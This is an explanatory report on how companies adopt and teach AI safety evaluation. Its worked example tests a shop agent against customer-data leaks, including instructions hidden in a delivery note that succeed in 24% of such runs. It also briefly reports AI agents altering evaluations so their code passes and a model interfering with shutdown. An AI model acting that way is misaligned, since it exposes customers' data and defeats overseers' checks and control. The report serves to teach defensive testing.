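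A moral argument seems to matter most for the first few people who adopt safety evaluation. Volunteers started much of the early work because they thought it was right, and some took career risks to do it. But a moral argument does not give later adopters time for the work or protection from an annoyed manager.

The best-supported way for a company to increase evaluation is to require it, set aside time for it, automate the parts that software does well, and have respected staff demonstrate the rest. Nobody yet knows how much each of these measures contributes. Only two of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. A large company could learn more by requiring randomly chosen teams to run a new test, having a colleague demonstrate it to half of them, and comparing how many serious faults each group finds and fixes.

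### Does required evaluation turn into box-ticking?

Practitioners themselves raise this objection. Some of Madaio and colleagues' participants remembered teams completing security checklists and then wrongly taking them as proof that their product was secure. Others warned that a numerical target would be easy to game, and that companies often reward managers for appearing to have done the right thing. In aviation, researchers found after a series of airline crashes in the 1980s that pilots sometimes skipped checklist items or combined several because they seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions.

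Required tests can also narrow what people look for. One expert in Ren and colleagues' study received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous medical advice that contains none of the listed terms.

Even a badly completed formal check is arguably often better than voluntary evaluation. Before formal procedures existed, many teams did no fairness testing at all, and a bad check at least leaves a record that somebody can challenge. A formal process can also protect the person who raises a problem. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study hoped a checklist would let them speak up without looking like troublemakers, because raising concerns would be part of the process.

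Another response is to design the requirement so that teams cannot meet it by ticking boxes. Madaio and colleagues' checklist has no pass marks. It asks teams to "scrutinize" a design for possible harms and to seek the views of people it might affect, which should start a discussion. This makes sense early in a project, but at a release gate somebody has to decide whether the product passes, and a team under pressure can hold a discussion and then launch anyway. A gate needs a standard set in advance, with some of the tests hidden from the team that built the product.

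Usefulness also matters. Witschey and colleagues point out that hospital staff often get around rules requiring them to scan barcodes on patients and drugs, even though a mistake could be fatal. The developers they interviewed followed the rules on security tools, perhaps because those who used the tools generally thought the tools helped them do better work faster. Engineers have less reason to fake an evaluation if it regularly finds faults they want to fix.

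Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where several groups recommended a power to veto AI systems regardless of other considerations. A check is harder to treat as a formality when a bad result can stop the work. Neither Microsoft's final security review nor OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has that much power, because senior managers can overrule both.

The objection is strongest where the people who complete a check also judge their own work, and where doing it badly has no consequences. It is a good reason to change how a company runs required evaluations, but not a strong one for making them voluntary.

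### Where the security precedent fails

A tool found the X server flaw by flagging a command that read text without limiting its length. A programmer could add a limit, run the tool again, and send users a corrected version. Many security flaws have a known location and a small repair, though the testers of the weather system found that not all do.

Developers often cannot locate the source of a tendency that a model has learned, or fix it reliably. Suppose a test finds that a model exaggerates its success in 3% of programming tasks. The result does not identify a faulty line of code to repair, and further training may change other behaviour or only teach the model to pass the test.

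This weakens the belief that a tool makes the job easier, which was one of the better predictors of tool use in Witschey and colleagues' survey. A security tool often finds a problem that a programmer can fix in an afternoon, whereas a behavioural evaluation may reveal, a week before launch, a problem that nobody knows how to solve. Teams also find it harder to show managers any progress. A security team can count the flaws it has closed, but the rate at which a model misbehaves changes with the wording of the test.

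Microsoft's precedent applies better to the ordinary software around a model than to the model's tendencies. If a classifier is switched off for one group of users, or a test environment has an open route to the internet, engineers can usually find the fault, fix it and add an automatic check. A company could require those checks in much the way Microsoft did. Tests of a model's tendencies need to start earlier, while the team can still change the training data, limit the model's permissions or choose a different model.

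## How are practitioners taught to carry out safety evaluation?

A lack of expertise was one of the most common obstacles in Deng and colleagues' review, so a company that requires safety evaluation also needs people who know how to do it. They need six skills: turning a feared harm into a claim that a test could disprove, building tasks, drawing out the model's full ability, grading, statistics, and writing up the result for the decision-maker.

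### Testing whether an agent reveals customers' data

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer questions about orders. The model can look up any order in the shop's database, and the managers fear that it will reveal one customer's data to another.

The evaluators first work out who might get customers' data and how, because "the agent might leak data" is too vague to test. A stalker might pretend to be the victim's husband. A thief might hide instructions to the agent in the delivery note of his own order. The agent might confuse two customers with the same name. The evaluators then write a specific claim that the agent reveals somebody else's address, phone number or order history in fewer than 1% of the conversations in which a customer tries to get it. Before any testing, the managers agree that the agent will not handle real orders unless the results support this claim.

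The evaluators build a copy of the shop with invented customers. Each customer has a unique address and phone number, so software can recognise them. The evaluators write 60 scenarios, ten for each of six ways the data might leak. They also write some ordinary requests, because an agent that refused to discuss any order would pass the privacy test but be useless.

A clean result means little if the agent could not have failed, for example because its lookup tool was broken. The evaluators therefore check that the tool works by logging in as authorised staff and asking for a customer's address. They also try hard to make the agent fail, for instance by having a second model play the thief and change its approach after each refusal.

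A program then searches the agent's replies and actions for the invented details. It has to search both because the agent might refuse in its reply and then email the file. The search would miss a phone number spelled out in words, so another model reads every conversation, and people check a sample of that model's verdicts.

The team runs each scenario five times, which makes 300 conversations. Data gets out in 12 of them, or 4%, and all 12 involve a hidden delivery note. The agent fails in 24% of the 50 conversations with hidden notes and in none of the other 250. The overall 4% depends on the mix of scenarios the evaluators chose, so they should report the two results separately. Even the 250 conversations without a leak don't support the claim for the other five routes. If all 250 were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1.2%, but repeated runs of one scenario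 are not independent.

The report to the managers can fit on a page. It should identify the version of the agent and its tools, state the claim and the agreed limit, give both results, include one transcript of a leak, and list what nobody tested, such as phone calls. It should also recommend a decision. The best fix here is outside the model, in the database, which should return only the logged-in customer's orders. A programmer can check that restriction with an ordinary software test, and the evaluators can then repeat their own test with new scenarios.

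### Learning with Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides a free, open-source program called Inspect for running tests like this. The software developer JJ Allaire created it during a sabbatical with the institute, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). A short example from Posit, the company Allaire founded, shows the three parts of an Inspect evaluation: a dataset that holds the questions, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer that grades them. In the shop exercise, the dataset would contain the scenarios, the solver would run the agent, and the scorer would look for the invented details.

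The documentation teaches largely through annotated examples. It also introduces a viewer for reading individual transcripts, which a learner could use to check whether a clean result came from a careful agent or a broken lookup tool.

Beginners can also run evaluations that other people have built. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a library of dozens of them, covering subjects such as coding, cybersecurity and safeguards. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, is still in beta. One evaluation in the library, UK AISI's *AgentThreatBench*, resembles the shop exercise. It tests how well agents resist threats catalogued by OWASP, a software security organisation. These include "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful content in an agent's stored information.

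People who run a ready-made evaluation learn to use the software, but they don't practice choosing which harm to test for or writing the tasks. They can also easily produce a score without understanding it.

Inspect's guide for language models recommends giving a model the documentation so that it can help the learner. This saves time, but *New ARENA material*, an announcement of new course exercises, warns that AI agents may change an evaluation to make their own code pass. Learners need to be able to read the evaluation to notice such a change.

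### What the courses cover

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that lasts up to five weeks, one of them on evaluations. *Designing evals*, a study guide to its material, describes the first exercises. Learners describe a threat, specify what they want to measure, and write about 20 questions by hand, which helps them recognise bad questions before a model produces hundreds like them. They then have a language model generate questions, and score and filter them to get about 300. They also check the balance of the answers, because if the dangerous answer were always "A", a model that merely preferred "A" would look dangerous. Later exercises cover Inspect and agents.

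Apollo Research's *An Opinionated Evals Reading List* recommends ARENA's method for generating questions and discloses that Apollo contributed to it. The list calls an earlier collection of 154 model-written benchmarks influential but not very high-quality, because an early model wrote the questions. For agent evaluations, it suggests starting with the appendix of a 2023 paper on autonomous tasks by Kinniment and colleagues.

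Newcomers can also practise on somebody else's evaluation. They read its questions closely, note any that have a wrong answer or measure the wrong thing, and write a scale from 1 to 10 with an example for each score. A language model then rates all the questions on that scale, and the learner checks whether the highest and lowest ratings make sense.

ARENA's 2026 exercises give more attention to interpreting results. In one, learners study a model that interfered with an attempt to shut it down before it had finished its tasks. They change details of the test to find out whether the behavior came from misalignment or had an innocent explanation, such as confusion. In another, they build a small version of Petri, an automated auditing tool.

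BlueDot Impact offers a shorter introduction, a free 30-hour online course that students take in small groups over six days or six weeks. *Unit 3* covers evaluations, with 40 minutes of required reading plus exercises. One reading is about whether models resist shutdown out of self-preservation or because their instructions are ambiguous. Students can learn why evaluations matter from the reading, but they would need much more practice to design a good one.

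The *International Programme on AI Evaluations* is an academic course with a practical activity in every module. Its subjects include experimental method, benchmarks and red teaming. Its organisers argue that people often confuse these techniques and so don't learn how to combine them.

### METR's fill-in policies

METR has published two template policies that teach developers by having them fill in the blanks. One, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. The template has blanks for the maximum score the developer sets on each of several inexpensive benchmarks, with reference scores beside them. On BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%.

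A developer might write 15% in that blank. If its model scores 12%, the simpler rules continue to apply, provided the model is also below every other limit and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If it scores 18%, the fuller rules take effect immediately, however badly it does on the other tests. Until then, the developer can postpone:

- intensive tests for dangerous capabilities, which may include studies with human participants;
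- the stronger security that the template attaches to dangerous models;
- safety cases that a third party must approve before further training of its leading models;
- an annual outside audit of whether it has followed the policy.

The developer still has to run the inexpensive tests during development and before release, and publish the scores with each model. It must also forecast how much more training compute would take a model over a limit, and consult an outside auditor regularly. The template suggests doing so every three to six months.

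The reference scores come from 2024 models, and a small developer building on a capable open-weight model today may already exceed them. It could stay under the simpler rules by raising its limits to match the current frontier, but this would defeat the purpose of the limits, because a model doesn't become less useful for making a weapon when other models improve.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for frontier developers, follows the EU's Code of Practice and states many evaluation skills as specific requirements. Evaluators should know whether anyone spent at least one full-time week improving the model's performance on complex agent tasks. They should run agents until performance levels off or the cost matches what a skilled person would charge. Evaluation teams need members with relevant qualifications, such as three years of applied experience, so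 a week's course alone would not be enough.

METR's template leaves some of the hardest decisions blank, including what level of ability to manipulate people would be unacceptable. METR also warns that its example safeguards may be inadequate. The document is in the public domain, so a company could copy the rest of the text without learning much. If staff can explain why they set a limit at 15% rather than 25%, that is a better sign that they have learned something.

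### What the courses have measured

ARENA publishes the most detailed results. It asks participants to rate themselves out of ten before and after the course, and the table shows the averages for its three most recent groups.

| Group | Participants | Confidence in evaluations, before and after | Confidence in designing an evaluation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 8.7 |
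| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 6.4 → 9.3 |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 8.1 |

The preceding group reported a similar rise in confidence, from 3.9 to 7.5. The pattern is consistent, but it shows only how people felt about their skills, and they can become more confident without getting better at finding flaws in a test. The starting figures are also uncertain. Some participants in the 2025 group said they hadn't known enough at the start to judge what they lacked, and ARENA gives that group's initial confidence as 4.2 in one place and 3.9 in another.

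Of the 27 people who started the summer 2026 course, 26 finished it. But ARENA had chosen them from 571 applicants, partly for technical ability, so less selective courses may have lower completion rates. Participants estimated that they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, only about a day and a half longer than the taught version. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including baselines and statistical significance. Without that guidance, a learner doing the shop exercise might have accepted 250 clean conversations as proof.

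There is less evidence about participants' later work. Six of the 26 had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety when the summer course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Two others were in hiring processes that the programme had led to. ARENA also lists Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI as employers of former participants, but doesn't say how many work at each. Having a job in the field doesn't show that the course improved someone's evaluations.

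BlueDot Impact's course pages describe the content, length and format, but not what students can do afterwards. No published study appears to test students' practical skills before and after any of these courses, or to compare students with similar people who did not attend.

A popular course could run that comparison by selecting 120 suitable applicants, admitting 60 at random, and leaving the other 60 to learn however they liked. Six months later, everyone would review an unfamiliar evaluation with several planted faults, such as a broken tool that makes the agent look safe, or a grader that misses paraphrases. The markers would not know who had taken the course. If the course raised the share of people who found a particular fault from 30% to 55%, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

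The researchers should also examine each person's next evaluation at work, if the employer allows it. They could check whether the person set the pass mark before testing, compared the automatic grader with human judgements, and reported uncertainty. They should also ask whether the result changed a decision, because even an excellent evaluation doesn't protect people if managers ignore it.

### Do engineers and researchers need different teaching?

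Chrome for Developers has a series for web developers that relates testing a language model to the web testing they already do. It covers simple rules that code can check, then AI judges. *Lecture 12* of the RLHF Book's course on training language models instead explains how evaluation methods changed as models went from continuing text to following instructions and then acting as agents. Researchers need that history to understand why scores from different periods may not be comparable.

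In the shop exercise, a software engineer would probably be quick to ask why the agent can read every customer's orders. But an engineer used to pass-or-fail tests may run each scenario once and accept a clean result as final. A machine-learning researcher is more likely to repeat the runs and question the grader's results, but may spend a week improving the model's refusals when one database restriction would prevent most of the leaks. These are tendencies, and ARENA's averages cover whole groups, so they can't show whether the two professions learn differently.

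Separate introductions for engineers and researchers make sense, with more statistics for engineers and more on permissions and system design for researchers. The two groups should do the main exercise together, because at work they will have to agree on who tests what.
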